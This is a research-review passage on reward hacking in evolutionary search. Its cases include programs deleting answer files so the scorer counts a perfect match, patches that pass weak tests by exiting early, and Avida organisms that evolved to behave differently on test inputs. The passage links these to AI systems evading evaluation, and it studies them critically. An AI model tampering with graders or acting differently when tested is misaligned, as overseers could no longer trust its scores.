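Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures were no better than random, despite their almost perfect scores in the learned game. At 0.10, selection contributed little to this failure, because the monsters in the learned game never fire and any controller would survive. Higher temperatures restore the fireballs and make tricks that depend on one exact prediction less reliable. Too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from, which is presumably why 1.30 did worse than 1.15. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, also reports that a higher temperature helps keep the controller from exploiting M's flaws.

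This case is unusual because the table measures the exploit against the true objective. The real game provides a held-out score (one from tests not used in the search), and the gap between the last two columns shows how misleading each simulator was. The table doesn't show how many of the controllers found the fireball trick, or how long they took.

### A program that deleted the correct answers

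In the exploits so far, the scorer kept working as designed, even if it gave the wrong result. In another set of program-repair experiments, a candidate damaged the scorer. The researchers had stored the correct outputs in text files, and the fitness function rewarded programs for matching those files as closely as possible. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, though they were still visibly broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code treated a missing file as a perfect match.

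Lehman and colleagues report that the candidate's peers also got perfect scores, so the filter had no basis for favoring the program that performed the deletion. The exploit had to appear only once and did not have to be inherited, because every program tested after the deletion benefited from it. A researcher who examined only the top scorers could have missed the cause, since most of them contained no code for deleting anything.

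The example therefore shows only that blind variation can produce, within several generations, an action that disables a scorer. It doesn't show selection refining that action, and once the files were gone, the scores could no longer guide the search. Storing the answers where candidates can't write to them would prevent this exploit, as would scoring a missing file as a failure.

### Circuits that used the laboratory

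Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They used a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in many ways, and they left out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the frequency. According to Dharna and colleagues, the score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady frequency. Bird and Layzell rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search an easy place to start.

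One circuit earned a nearly perfect score for oscillating at the target frequency, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency jumped around. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Bird and Layzell measured each output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were stable enough over that time to score well. The starter reward had also favored circuits that amplified signals, even noise, and amplification is a step toward a radio. This exploit could not have existed in a simulation without radio waves.

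Adrian Thompson's circuit is a less clear case, because it did the job it was scored on. Thompson evolved the connections on a chip with reprogrammable wiring to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations a circuit did so perfectly. However, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. When Thompson disabled parts of the chip that had no apparent role in the circuit, it performed worse, which suggests that those parts affected it through some electromagnetic coupling.

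Lehman and colleagues list this result among valid but unexpected solutions, and that seems right for Thompson's stated task. If an engineer wanted a design that worked on a thousand chips, the same circuit would be an exploit of a test that used only one. Testing each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures would remove the advantage of relying on local conditions, but it would require more measurements per candidate.

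### Unexpected solutions that worked

The searches that find exploits also find surprising things that people want. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage in under two minutes, so they first evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many categories instead of one overall winner. They categorized gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and looked for the fastest in each category. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

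Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, so its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploit, while Lehman and colleagues count the elbow walker as a legitimate solution. The behaviors are nearly the same, but their purposes differ, since a robot with damaged feet might need to walk on its elbows.

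In other cases, experimenters could not tell what an odd result meant until they investigated it. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a problem in which a program must pass on one of several input signals. The system returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work, and the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring. When they checked one solution against every possible input, it was always correct, because it used the order in which the software evaluated its rules. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen found that evolution was taking five times as long as before to make a robot arm reach a target. A bug in the new version of the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, and the arm was reaching the target by swinging its elbow so hard that the whole robot turned.

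Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive toward a light, and their results may help explain why a search finds one solution rather than another. The textbook design connects each of two light sensors to the wheel on the opposite side, but many of the evolved robots spun toward the light in loops instead. The researchers found that a very large part of the space of possible settings produces spinning, while the textbook design requires a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part. Spinning also worked at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between robots. A blind search is likely to find common solutions first, and whether they are good or exploits depends on the task and the score.

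### What the accounts record about speed

Estimating u from a case requires the number of candidates per generation, the generation in which the exploit first appeared, and the number of runs that never produced it. The table lists what the two collections report, except for the Q\*bert figures, which come from the original paper. A dash means the collection gives no figure or fix, although the original publication may.

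| Case | Candidates per generation | Time to the result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims: falling creatures | — | — | Let bodies settle before scoring |
| Krcah: towers and pole-vaulters | — | — | New definition, which also failed |
| GenProg: empty list | — | — | Changed score or banned behavior |
| GenProg: sleeping programs | — | — | Changed score or banned behavior |
| Program repair: deleted files | — | "Several generations" | Changed score or banned behavior |
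| Feldt: aircraft brakes | — | "Almost immediately" | — |
| Q\*bert: million-point bug | 798 | After the early checkpoint, within ten hours; one run of three | — |
| Doom: vanishing fireballs | — | — | More randomness in the learned game |
| Bird and Layzell: radio | — | — | — |
| Thompson: chip-specific circuit | — | 5,000 generations to a perfect circuit | — |

None of these rows yields a good estimate of u. "Almost immediately" suggests that Feldt's overflow was common among early candidates, but that could mean one in 50 if each generation had 50 candidates, or one in 5,000 if it had 5,000. Thompson's whole circuit took 5,000 generations to evolve, but its dependence on temperature may have appeared at any point, including the start. The Q\*bert case comes closest, but the paper doesn't report how often the bug turned up among the 798 copies before it became established.

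The cases do agree with one part of the theory. The exploits that contributors remember evolution finding quickly needed only a crude action, such as braking too hard or deleting a file. But speed is described for only two such exploits, and contributors may be more likely to mention the time when they recall a sudden discovery.

### How much weight the stories can bear

The stories are strong evidence about how the exploits worked, because in most of them someone who knew the code traced the high score to a particular line, measurement or physical effect. Fixing the problem then tested the explanation. Ellefsen's networks lost their shortcut when the objects came in random order, and Sims's creatures evolved other ways of moving once their initial fall no longer counted. When the first fix failed, as it did for Krcah's jumpers and for the digital organisms that played dead, the failure revealed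 another gap in the score.

These case reports are weak evidence of how often evolution finds exploits, because nobody submitted the runs that produced ordinary results. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the number and variety of their examples suggest surprise is common in digital evolution. That may be true, but more than 50 researchers could also have supplied 32 stories if only one run in a thousand went wrong. Dharna and colleagues asked for unsafe behavior in their call for stories, which biased the sample further, so the share of exploits among their 26 stories can't be used to estimate the share among experiments.

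Other pressures make exploits look rarer than they are. Researchers usually leave failed versions of an experiment out of their papers, and they can report only the exploits they noticed. They found many of these exploits because a score looked too good, as with Krcah's tenfold improvement or Feldt's perfect landings. An exploit that raised a score by 5% might have gone unnoticed. In the geology project, even very high scores looked like a success until a specialist saw the results. The collections do not show whether this underreporting is larger or smaller than the bias toward good stories.

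Repeated discoveries are somewhat better evidence than single ones. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning later produced bodies that exploited falling much as Sims's creatures had. Lehman and colleagues say that robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls because of a bug in the game engine. Both reports suggest that some exploits are easy to find from many starting points, though neither includes the number of attempts.

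Lehman and colleagues propose a survey that asks researchers how often such surprises happen to them. This would be an improvement because it would include researchers with no striking case to report, but the answers would still depend on what people noticed and remembered. Measuring the rate requires inspecting every result from a known set of runs, as later audits of GenProg's patches did.

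## Evolved behavior that looks like deception or self-protection

Most of the exploits in the case reports resemble cheating on an exam. Other evolved behavior looks more like lying to an examiner, misleading a rival or guarding against being changed. Experimenters often describe it in those words, which suggest that the program understands what it is doing. The programs are usually simple enough for researchers to check whether the behavior requires any understanding.

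### Conditional rules and plans

A conditional rule ties an action to an input, such as "if the floor sensor reads dark, stop". A program can inherit the whole rule and follow it without computing anything about the result. To plan, a program has to predict the results of at least two actions, compare the predictions, and act on the comparison.

In familiar conditions, a rule and a plan can produce the same behavior. Their behavior differs when an experimenter changes the consequences of an action but not the input. A rule keeps producing the action after it has stopped being useful, until selection or learning changes the rule, while a planner with access to the new facts can change its behavior immediately.

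Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment in which Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms lost points for leaving the trail and could not sense its end, so the researchers expected even the best ones to go one step too far. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at a fixed number, which matched the length of the trail. It would presumably have stopped at the same count on a longer trail, but an observer who saw only the original one might think the organism knew where the food ran out.

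A reaction to a disturbance isn't enough to establish a goal either. In *Limbomorphs*, Alvarez and Levin (2026) disturbed animated patterns that people had evolved by picking the ones they liked. Some of the patterns look like moving creatures, and different "species" reacted in different ways. But the patterns are three-second loops, and the software doesn't define a creature or an environment. Alvarez and Levin discuss whether the reactions are a form of navigation or only look like one.

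### Playing dead in Avida

Charles Ofria's experiment is probably the best-known case of evolved behavior that looks deceptive. Avida organisms can earn extra processor time, which lets them replicate faster, by reading binary numbers, doing logical calculations on them and outputting the results (*Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, 2017).

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can replicate faster by doing tasks, or they can become less vulnerable to harmful mutations. He wanted to isolate the second effect, so he tried to block every mutation that increased replication speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experiment went like this:

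1. Avida paused at every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates in the population stayed constant for a while, then started to rise.
2. Ofria traced the rise to the test's fixed inputs, which had come to make the organisms stop replicating.
3. He changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now did the speed-giving tasks only some of the time, so a fast mutant could pass the test by luck.
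4. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This finally worked.

Checking a single input bit can be enough to make an organism behave differently in the test than in the main environment. Suppose a mutant skips its rewarded task whenever the first bit of its input is 1, and the fixed test input starts with 1. The mutant never does the task in the test, so it looks no faster than its parent. In the main environment, the first bit is 0 about half the time, and when it is 0 the mutant does the task and gets the extra speed. A rule that checked more bits would distinguish the test inputs more precisely.

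The same mutant would pass Ofria's second, randomized test half the time, so the behavior that got past it may have existed before he introduced the test.

The rule could also have appeared before the organisms had any extra speed to hide. A mutation that halts replication only on the test inputs makes almost no difference in the main environment, where those inputs are rare. It also passes the test, because an organism that doesn't replicate is not faster than its parent. Any later mutation that speeds up its descendants would pass too, so this one change could have allowed a long series of improvements. That would fit the flat period followed by a rise. Lehman and colleagues do not give the order of the changes.

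In their example of the randomized test, 100 new mutants can do a task that doubles their replication speed. If they always do the task, the test deletes all 100. If each does it half the time, about 50 skip it during the test and survive, and in the main environment they replicate on average 1.5 times as fast as their ancestors. Mutants that did the task 90% of the time would replicate 1.9 times as fast, but only about 10 would survive the test.

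An exact copy contains no new mutation, so it goes untested. Let m be the fraction of copies that do mutate, and suppose the test deletes half of those. For each surviving copy that an ancestor would make, the half-time performer makes 1.5 × (1 − m/2). This is more than one whenever m is below two thirds, so the habit can spread even if the test catches half of the mutants it examines. (The calculation assumes that the test compares every mutant with the slower ancestral speed, and it ignores other harm from mutations.)

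After the last fix, Ofria measured speed in the same place where it gave organisms an advantage, so they could no longer be fast there while looking slow when measured.

To plan this, an organism would have to predict that replicating fast in the test leads to deletion, and hold back for that reason. It is hard to see how an Avida organism could learn this, because it faces the test only once, when it first appears, and leaves no descendants if it fails. One could check directly by keeping the fixed inputs but no longer deleting fast mutants. Organisms with an inherited rule would still halt on those inputs, even though halting no longer protected them. Lehman and colleagues do not report that anyone tried this.

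The account of this episode comes from Ofria's recollection. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2001 *Nature* paper by Claus Wilke, Ofria and others for the research Ofria was doing at the time. But the paper's abstract and introduction describe a different experiment, a competition between fast-replicating and mutation-resistant organisms, and do not mention organisms that play dead.

Zimmer (2005) published an earlier version in *Discover* magazine, based on an interview with Ofria. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they met the test inputs, so they gave up the rewarded tasks but not necessarily replication. Zimmer does not mention the randomized inputs or the tracking of lineages, and describes the aim as seeing what would happen if Ofria stopped the organisms from adapting. In both versions, the test inputs triggered the behavior and replication rates rose anyway.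 Zimmer's version fits better with what happened after the randomization, when the organisms were skipping tasks.

Neither account gives the population size, the number of generations, the number of runs or the evolved code. People now cite the case in arguments about AI systems that behave differently when tested, but they can't use it to estimate how often or how quickly such a rule evolves.

### Robots that signaled in the wrong place

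A robot experiment is much better documented. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three meters square, with a food source and a poison source that both glowed red. A robot could tell them apart only at close range, using sensors that read the color of the floor. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for each one spent at the poison.

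Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot could therefore lose points by attracting others to the food.

The ten robots in each colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and selection favored either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, the researchers did 20 runs of 500 generations with 100 colonies, starting from random neural networks. They also repeated the runs with the blue lights disabled.

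| Robots in a colony | What selection favored | Signals that evolved | Effect of having lights on colony scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from food in all 20 runs | Lower |

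Signaling near poison was useful in the first three cases because robots in those colonies mostly avoided blue light. In the poison-signaling colonies of the first row, robots that detected poison lit up 82.3% of the time. The figures for the second and third rows were 18.3% and 24.0%.

In the last row, the signals were misleading. Robots tended to turn on their lights far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they still tended to approach blue light. Their colonies scored worse than colonies with no working lights. Floreano and colleagues do not report how often these robots gave a false signal, or in which generation the behavior began. But each run scored 1,000 robots per generation, so a population needed at most 500,000 scored robots to evolve the behavior. All 20 runs evolved it, which is strong evidence that the result is common under these conditions, though 20 successes can't rule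 out a failure rate of up to about 14%.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a misleading light because blue light had once been a sign of food. In their account, robots in early generations lit up at random, but they gathered around the food, so there was more blue light there and selection favored approaching it. Lighting up elsewhere then became an advantage because it drew competitors away. When the researchers forced robots to light up at random in a separate experiment, attraction to blue light did evolve. The later steps are a reconstruction, but attraction to blue light declined during the last 200 generations, as expected if the signal had become less reliable.

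The robots' neural networks are small enough that we can work out how they could produce this behavior. Each has ten inputs connected directly to three outputs, two for driving and one for the light. For each output, the network multiplies every input by an inherited number, called a weight, and adds up the results. The light goes on if its total is above zero. The red glow of the food and poison is visible across the whole arena, so a positive weight on red vision keeps the light on while a robot is roaming. A stronger negative weight on the food sensor turns the light off at the food. After the robot leaves, the food signal fades by 5% every twentieth of a second and drops below half in 0.7 seconds, so the light soon comes back on.

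Blind variation can find those weights easily. In a random network, each weight has the right sign about half the time. A genome has 240 bits, and each bit has a 1% chance of mutating, so about 2.4 bits change per copy on average. Selection can then adjust the strengths.

This network can't plan, because its outputs depend only on what the robot senses now and on traces of food and poison that fade within a few seconds. It can't store predictions of where other robots would go with the light on and with it off, or compare them. To claim planning, an experimenter would need a larger network and evidence that it compared such predictions. That evidence might be a robot that stopped misdirecting its neighbors, without further evolution, once there was room for all of them at the food.

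Lehman and colleagues describe another surprise from the research that led to a 2009 paper by Mitri, Floreano and Keller on information suppression in robots with conflicting interests. The researchers expected competing robots to leave their lights off. Some still lit up after finding food, but then drove behind it, where it hid the light from the others. This detail comes from a personal communication and doesn't include how many generations the behavior took to evolve or how often it occurred.

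A robot can drive behind the food without knowing what other robots can see. In the 2007 arena, the food was near a corner, so most robots searching for it would approach from the same side. A robot that kept rolling for a moment after its floor sensor detected food could end up on the far side. If fewer competitors then arrived, selection would favor whatever weights made it stop late.

### Parasites and cheaters in Tierra

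The programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra evolved to exploit one another, although they had no explicit score to exploit. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but Lehman and colleagues report that complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Parasites emerged within a few million instructions, and other forms of exploitation followed.

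Parasites were possible in Tierra because its programs can run each other's code. A Tierra program jumps to a short pattern of bits that complements one in its own code, rather than to a numbered location as most programs do, and the matching pattern may be in a neighbor's program. A parasite can therefore run its neighbor's copying routine without any instruction for finding a host. It saves processor time because it has less code to copy.

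Changing a pattern can break the match and make a host immune, until a parasite evolves a new pattern that matches. Ray called these contests bit-string races. Each change is a copying error that happened to leave more descendants, although the sequence looks like moves and countermoves.

Hyper-parasites then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite runs a neighbor's code, the neighbor's instructions control the parasite's processor. A hyper-parasite uses that processor, along with its own, to copy itself. A small change to the copying routine could be enough to produce this trap-like behavior. If the routine looks up the hyper-parasite's location and length before every copy, any processor that enters it will start copying the hyper-parasite.

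Tierra also evolved cooperators, which ran part of their own code and part of an identical neighbor's. This worked as long as the neighbor's code sent the processor back. Cheaters' code captured processors passing between cooperators. A cooperator had no information about whose code it was running, though Lehman and colleagues say that cheaters exploited the cooperators' "implicit trust". The researchers do not report how long hyper-parasites or cheaters took to evolve.

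All of these programs inherit the same basic rule of jumping to the matching pattern and running the code there. A planning parasite would have to do more, such as examine several neighbors, predict how many copies each would yield, and choose among them.

### Programs that resist change

Evolved programs can also look as if they are defending themselves against the search. Early researchers in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, found that their programs kept growing until evolution became very slow, a problem they named bloat. They could delete most of the added code without changing what the programs did.

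Useless code can protect the rest of a program. Suppose a program has 50 essential instructions, and each copy gets one change in a random place. With 50 useless instructions added, half the copies escape damage, and with 450 added, 90% do. If both versions score the same and damaged copies leave no descendants, the longer program's descendants multiply 1.8 times as fast per generation, so after ten generations their number relative to the shorter program's has grown more than 350-fold. Extra code would not protect the essential instructions if every instruction had its own fixed chance of changing.

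Bloat can hold back the whole search. Large programs take more time and memory to test, and most changes to them land in useless code, so they rarely improve anything. A bloated program contains no instruction for protecting itself, but it descends from programs that had more undamaged offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe this figuratively as evolution having its own "agenda", separate from the programmer's.

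In an experiment by Jeff Clune and colleagues, digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. Evolution turned mutation off, although many researchers had expected an evolvable rate to improve long-term adaptation. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that inherit a low mutation rate have more healthy offspring in the next generation, and they need to inherit nothing else for this to happen. The useful mutations they miss would have helped only later.

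Lehman and colleagues note that selection no longer drives mutation rates to the minimum when it does not focus on short-term improvement. *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments* also starts from the expectation that selection should favor the lowest possible mutation rate, but it models an environment that keeps changing. In that model, mutation rates evolve toward a level above zero, close to those of real microbes.

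When mutation rates are high and organisms can't lower them, selection can favor programs that mutations damage less. In a 2001 paper, Wilke, Ofria and others studied this by evolving two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these types compete at various mutation rates, the slower type won in all 12 cases once the rate was high enough. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest", referring to a broad, low peak on a map of fitness.

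A slower-replicating program can outcompete a faster one if mutations are less likely to damage it. Suppose one program replicates 1.5 times as fast as another but has 80 instructions that a mutation would ruin, while the slower program has 40. If each instruction mutates with probability μ, the fast program makes undamaged copies at a rate of 1.5(1 − μ)⁸⁰ and the slow one at a rate of (1 − μ)⁴⁰. These rates are equal when μ is about 1%, and the slow program outcompetes the fast one at higher mutation rates.

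Wilke and Adami (2003) add that the pressure to resist mutations can be stronger than the pressure to replicate quickly, so a population's average fitness can rise while its members' replication rates fall. Edlund and Adami found in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that, in many cases, up to 30% of mutations had no effect after organisms adapted to a high mutation rate.

Selection can protect a trait that harms the organism carrying it. Antoine Frénoy and colleagues used a system called Aevol to evolve organisms that secreted a substance useful to every organism nearby. They then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the experiment from the same starting point. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism, so a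 mutation that removed secretion was likely to ruin metabolism too. Lehman and colleagues call this "hiding" from natural selection, but the protection came only from the overlap between the genes.

In any of these cases, planned self-protection would require a program to predict a change to itself and act to prevent it. Fewer changes survive in bloated programs and overlapping genes because of how they are arranged, not because they respond to an approaching mutation.

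### The tester is misled either way

One could argue that the organisms' lack of understanding doesn't matter to the tester. Ofria's test was meant to keep faster organisms out of the population, but it let them in, and that failure would have been just as serious if they had understood the test.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point by analogy with camouflage, which helps prey survive whether or not the animal knows it is hiding, because predators eat the prey they see. Selection can likewise favor concealment from an evaluator even if the system has no mental states or drive for self-preservation.

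*Can AI Detect Life* (2026) shows that a simple search can mislead a tester using sequences that can't perceive it. The tester was a neural network trained to recognize self-replicating sequences. The researchers changed nine-letter sequences with a greedy hill climb, which keeps changes that raise a score, in this case the network's confidence. They did 1,560 runs for each setup. After 50 queries, the average confidence was about 83% for runs that started from random sequences and 77% for runs that started from one repeated letter. All the runs reached 100%, in as few as 150 queries, with sequences that couldn't replicate.

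The reply is right about how far to trust a test result. The difference between a rule and a plan matters more when the tester decides what to do next. A rule that depends on one set of inputs stops working when those inputs change, while a planner might work out that the new inputs are also a test. Ofria's experiment complicates this, because the population found a second way past the test after he randomized the inputs. But it did so only because new mutants arose and the ones that passed the test survived. Without new mutants, the organisms would have kept the rules they had, whereas a planner could look for a way around a new test before taking it.

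## Evolution experiments that counted successes, failures and exploits

The case reports mostly leave out searches that found nothing, so we can't tell from them how often selection finds an exploit. A few experiments with random variation report how many searches succeeded and how many failed. The most carefully controlled one concerns a legitimate function rather than an exploit, but it measured how far a search gets when partial progress isn't rewarded, which is also the situation with many exploits.

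### Half of the populations evolved a difficult function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 Avida populations from one hand-written program that could only copy itself. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and ran for about 15,900 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed. Organisms could earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logical functions. NOT and NAND, the easiest, each doubled an organism's speed, and EQU, the hardest, multiplied it by 32.

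EQU compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs 1 where their bits match and 0 where they differ. An organism gets no reward if any bit is wrong. Avida has only one logical instruction, which an organism must run at least five times to compute EQU. The shortest program the researchers wrote for it had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. About 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough to produce it, but the lines of descent leading to it included 51 to 721 generations in which the offspring differed from its parent. In 19 of the 23 populations, the last step was a single mutation.

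The researchers traced one of these lineages mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at step 111, after roughly 4,400 generations. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have survived because a useful mutation followed soon afterward. But the step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU, so the function depended on that mutation.

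Across the 23 populations, five of the mutations immediately before EQU were harmful, and EQU depended on three of them. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) tested whether such mutations aid adaptation by blocking harmful mutations in some populations of digital organisms, and the unrestricted populations reached higher fitness. Selection therefore does not always remove a harmful mutation before a second mutation can build on it, although in Lenski's lineage the second had to come almost at once.

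### The control in which simpler functions earned nothing

Lenski and colleagues evolved another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. These populations actually tested more genomes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and they reproduced faster. If each new genome had had the same chance of performing EQU in both experiments, about 33 of the 50 control populations should have evolved it. (With no successes in 50, a true success rate of up to 6% remains plausible.)

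Removing the rewards for only one or two of the simpler functions had a much smaller effect. The researchers removed the reward for each single function and each pair in turn, which made 36 versions of the environment, and ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), and at least once in every version. So EQU could evolve without the reward for any particular simpler function, as long as enough others were rewarded.

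The control helps show how many unrewarded steps selection can cross. In Avida, a given instruction mutates into another given instruction about once in 10,000 copies, so 16 specific changes would occur together in about one copy in 10⁶⁴. The real odds were far better, because many different programs perform EQU and harmless changes can build up over generations, but they were still too low for a search of about 1.1 billion genomes. No single mutation gives the ancestor even the simplest rewarded function, yet every population that reached EQU had already evolved at least four simpler functions. Selection could therefore cross a gap of several mutations but not one of about 16. The exact limit presumably depends on the population size, the mutation rate and how many programs perform the function.

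A blind search of this size should therefore find an exploit made of many parts only if some of them are useful before the exploit is complete. They may be useful for other functions. In the lineage that the researchers traced, EQU depended on 35 instructions, and 22 of them were also needed for simpler functions that already earned rewards. Similarly, a program that reads and compares its inputs to do a task legitimately already has many of the parts needed for a rule that reacts to test inputs, and selection favored those parts without any reference to the exploit.

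Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had stacked the deck by rewarding intermediate functions. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that the control showed what happens without them. Someone trying to predict exploits therefore needs to know whether the scorer's rewards for intended work also happen to reward the parts of an exploit.

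The last step to EQU destroyed at least one simpler function in 20 of the 23 populations, and in 20 it would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. If a new reward is large enough, selection can favor losing abilities that it favored earlier, and a high-scoring exploit could displace legitimate solutions in the same way.

### Patches that passed tests without fixing the bug

Program repair researchers have counted actual exploits. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) ran GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs. A GenProg mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with another, each with equal probability. The researchers ran ten searches per defect, each with a population of 40 and at most ten generations, and counted a defect as repaired if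 a candidate passed all the tests. By that rule, GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 defects at an average cost of $7.32.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the 414 patches behind this result. They also checked patches from two related systems, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which tries to skip edits equivalent to ones it has already tried. They ran each patched program on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. Then they examined whether the patches that passed had removed the defect, and for each patch that had not, they wrote a new test that exposed the failure.

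| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Gave correct output on every original test | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Removed the defect | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Passed every test and only deleted functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |

GenProg was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 defects, but it repaired 2 correctly. For 16 others, it found patches that passed the tests but were incorrect. For the remaining 37, none of its patches passed the tests.

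GenProg had accepted 304 failing patches because the code that ran the tests often did not check the output. A PHP script ran the tests for PHP, a programming language, and GenProg ran this script with the patched version of PHP. It then checked only part of the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops. A patch that made PHP quit immediately with an exit code of zero would pass every test, and conference slides by Qi, Long and colleagues show an accepted patch that did this. Such a patch belongs at step 3 on the scale of strategic-looking behavior, because it stopped the scorer from working. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, and 137 of the 155 libtiff patches gave wrong output.

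Most of the patches that actually passed the tests belong at step 1. Typically, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature. Some patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed an overflow check from libtiff and reopened a known security hole. But deleting code is sometimes right. GenProg's correct repair to Python removed 17 lines of date handling that the human developers had also removed.

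A third of GenProg's mutations are deletions, so patches that delete code are easy for it to generate. Its search space may have held no correct patch for most of the defects. Qi, Long and colleagues cite a later system whose search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained correct patches for only three of those 20. They also found that 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes in what a program did. If GenProg's search space held no correct patch for most of the defects, a longer search for those patches could have produced only more exploits or nothing. Qi, Long and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that GenProg searched too inefficiently to find the correct patches that were in its search space.

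The reruns fit either explanation. Qi, Long and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added their new tests and repeated every search that had given a wrong patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none.

These rates are better evidence than the story collections, because GenProg's developers had chosen the 105 defects as a representative benchmark, with no interest in finding exploits. The rates still depend heavily on how good the tests are. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019) summarizes a study of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs, in which tests that covered more of a program led to better patches. Similar problems appeared in Java programs, where a manual check of 84 patches in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) found correct repairs for nine bugs. The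 paper also attributes the problem to tests that trivial patches can pass.

### Random search found patches sooner

In *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair*, Qi, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether GenProg's wrong patches needed generations of selection or could be found by chance in a single draw. They built RSRepair, which replaces genetic programming with random search, so no candidate patch inherits anything from an earlier one. On 23 of 24 bugs, RSRepair needed fewer candidate patches and fewer test runs than GenProg.

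Qi, Long and colleagues offer a likely reason. Most of the defects caused just one test to fail. A candidate halfway to passing that test scores no better than the original program, so selection cannot favor it. Selection can remove candidates that break other tests, but that does not bring the rest any closer to a repair.

The comparison has serious flaws as a study of repair. All 24 bugs came from the 55 that GenProg had reportedly fixed, and RSRepair used the same faulty test scripts. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the first five RSRepair patches for each bug and found patches that passed the tests for only 10 of the 24. They also noticed that some reported counts of test runs were smaller than the number of tests, too few to show that a patch passes. The result mostly measures how quickly each method finds a patch that a weak scorer will accept. That is close to what a study of exploits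 needs to measure, and it suggests that these exploits did not need inheritance.

Qi, Long and colleagues then removed the randomness as well. Their program, Kali, tries a fixed list of at most 1,700 simple edits per defect, all of which only remove functionality, such as deleting a statement or forcing a condition to be true. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. GenProg found test-passing patches for 18.

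That leaves 24 defects on which Kali found only exploits. On each, at least one edit in 1,700 passed the tests, so even a blind search through the same list would find an exploit quickly. On another 78 defects, Kali found no passing patch. The chance that a candidate contains an exploit, u, therefore varied greatly between defects.

### Images that fooled neural networks

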